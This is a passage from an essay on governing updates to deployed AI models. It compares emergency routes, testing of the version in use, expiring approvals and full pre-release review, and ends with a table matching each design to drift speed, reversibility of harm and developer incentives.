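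An emergency route for AI updates therefore needs an automatic penalty. Removing an unreviewed fix could reopen the flaw it closed, so it might be better to suspend the team's right to use the route. The route should cover only the fix itself, or teams will add unrelated changes. DORA prefers to make the ordinary process fast enough for emergencies, so that teams aren't tempted to call everything urgent.

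### Testing the version in use

Reviewers usually ask whether an update is good enough without asking the same of the version it would replace. Suppose a hospital model must identify at least 90% of dying patients. The version in use passed that test three years ago but now identifies only 84%, and the company proposes an update that identifies 88%. A reviewer who tests only the update will reject it and leave patients with the worse model.

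Testing both versions on the same recent patients gives four possible results:

| | Version in use passes | Version in use fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Update passes** | Release the update if it is better | Release it quickly |
| **Update fails** | Keep the version in use | Restrict the better of the two, or withdraw both |

Afdideh and colleagues built this separation into their system for medical AI. In one simulated case, the system approved an update while raising an alarm about the released model. They argue that when the released model is dangerous, an acceptable replacement should come out sooner.

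Their other experiment shows how a fixed test can keep an old model in use. The models outlined brain tumours on scans, and a perfect outline scored 1. The seventh version scored 0.742 on a fixed set of scans, and the system rejected the next five because they scored lower on that set. One of them scored 0.707 there but 0.931 on the newest scans, the highest score any version had reached on a new batch. Those scans may have been easier. The rule didn't compare the two versions on them, so it couldn't show which would work better for new patients.

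Equal testing makes it harder for a company to protect a failing model by never proposing an update. It works best when someone has the power to act on the results. Feng and colleagues propose that regulators be able to suspend a model's licence if its performance drops at several sites, and that someone other than the vendor do the monitoring. Feng's learning-to-approve method already allows for every version being bad, since it can decline to make a prediction.

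Testing the deployed version of a chatbot in the same way as new versions could take little extra work. A company that adds a sycophancy test to its checks on new versions can run the same test on the version people are using.

### Approvals that expire

Permanent approval favours the model already in use, because removing it requires someone to gather evidence and make a decision. If approval expires, the developer must show that the model still works, so freezing a model no longer avoids review.

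Aviation has a version of this rule. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools used to build and check aircraft software. The standard lists changes that require a tool to qualify again, and treats the old approval as lapsed unless the applicant shows otherwise. The paper proposes that documents governing AI likewise state which events end their validity, when they expire even if no such event occurs, and who must start the next review.

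Other proposals tie permission more closely to current performance. *ARC* (2026) would let a robot's authorisation lapse once its operating record no longer supported it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would have regulators suspend or revoke permission after a serious incident or a change beyond the approved scope. The second proposal relies on officials to act, and the record on cancer drugs suggests that they don't do so reliably.

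In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence its own expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that when some evidence expires, not every test has to be repeated. Suppose a company's AI agent issues refunds, and a separate program blocks any refund above a limit. Replacing the model would invalidate tests of the agent's judgement, but not the test showing that the separate program enforces the limit. Small updates would then need little new evidence. Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated the method in practice.

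The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the model's performance drifts. If its AUROC falls by 0.01 a year and users can tolerate a loss of 0.03, an approval could last three years. Sudden changes, such as a pandemic or new staffing at a call centre, should also trigger a review, because a fixed date is little use against them.

Expiry could also overload reviewers. If FDA's 1,500 or so AI devices each needed renewal every three years, the agency would face about 500 extra reviews a year, which could delay new updates. Renewal might become a formality. And if an approval lapses when no replacement exists, patients could lose a model that was imperfect but better than nothing. Limiting the model's use before withdrawing it would reduce that danger.

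### When review has to come first

Releasing an update first and reviewing it later is safe only if someone can notice a fault and undo it before it does much harm. The total harm depends on how much the fault causes each day, how many days pass before the team reverses the update, and how much damage remains afterwards. Five conditions can make that total unacceptable.

Rolling back an update cannot undo irreversible harm, such as a patient's death after a missed alert. Staged rollout reduces the number of such deaths, but some may still occur.

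Some faults cause harm that appears slowly. If a cancer test misses tumours that doctors find 30 months later, every user may have the faulty version long before anyone knows. Reviewers have a better chance of catching the fault before release if they run the test on stored samples from patients whose outcomes they already know.

Some harms from chatbots are hard to detect, because people who have been subtly manipulated may not realise it, and criminals who get useful help won't report it.

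Once a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are stolen or openly released, anyone with a copy can keep running the model and train away its safeguards, whatever the developer does later. Review of an open release must therefore happen before publication and consider what others could turn the model into. Because a thief can take a model that the company never released, security must be in place before the weights exist.

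**Large jumps in capability.** Earlier tests may be of little use in judging a much more capable model. Staged rollout also offers less protection, because one malicious user could do enormous damage and even a small trial of a popular chatbot can reach millions of people. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes prior approval for the most advanced models, followed by periodic tests of their capabilities while they remain in use.

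Prior review helps in these cases only if its tests can reveal the danger. A committee that reads summaries for six months may offer less protection than experts who spend a week trying to misuse the model.

### Matching designs to conditions

The table shows where each design fits best. Most organisations would need several, since a model that normally drifts slowly may still need an urgent fix.

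| Design | Drift speed | Reversibility of harm | Speed of detection | Size of change | Developer's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Any | Light tiers only for reversible harm | Light tiers only if faults show quickly | Small, familiar changes in light tiers | Add random audits if the developer picks the tier |
| Peer review and automated tests | Fast | Reversible | Faults that tests reveal before release | Small | Developer suffers if the update fails |
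| Staged rollout with reversal | Fast, if there are many users | Mostly reversible | Minutes to weeks | Small or medium | An outsider sets the stopping rule if the developer wants a quick release |
| Parallel running | Slow or medium | Any, since nobody uses the new answers | Correct answers arrive during the test | Any | An outsider chooses the cases if the developer might favour the update |
| Review deadline | Medium or fast | Automatic release only for reversible harm | Automatic release only if faults show quickly | Small or medium | Developer submits complete evidence |
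| Emergency route | Sudden change or attack | The fix is easy to withdraw | Fast | One narrow fix | Misuse of the route has a cost |
| Testing the version in use | Any, with more frequent tests if fast | Any | Recent outcomes are available | Any, including no change | Developer gains little from updating |
| Expiring approval | Slow or medium, with triggers for sudden change | Any, if a fallback exists | Gradual decline that nobody would report | No change proposed | Developer tends to neglect old models |
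| Full review before release | Slow, or danger high enough to justify the wait | Irreversible | Slow or unreliable | Large jump in capability | Developer gains from a harmful update |
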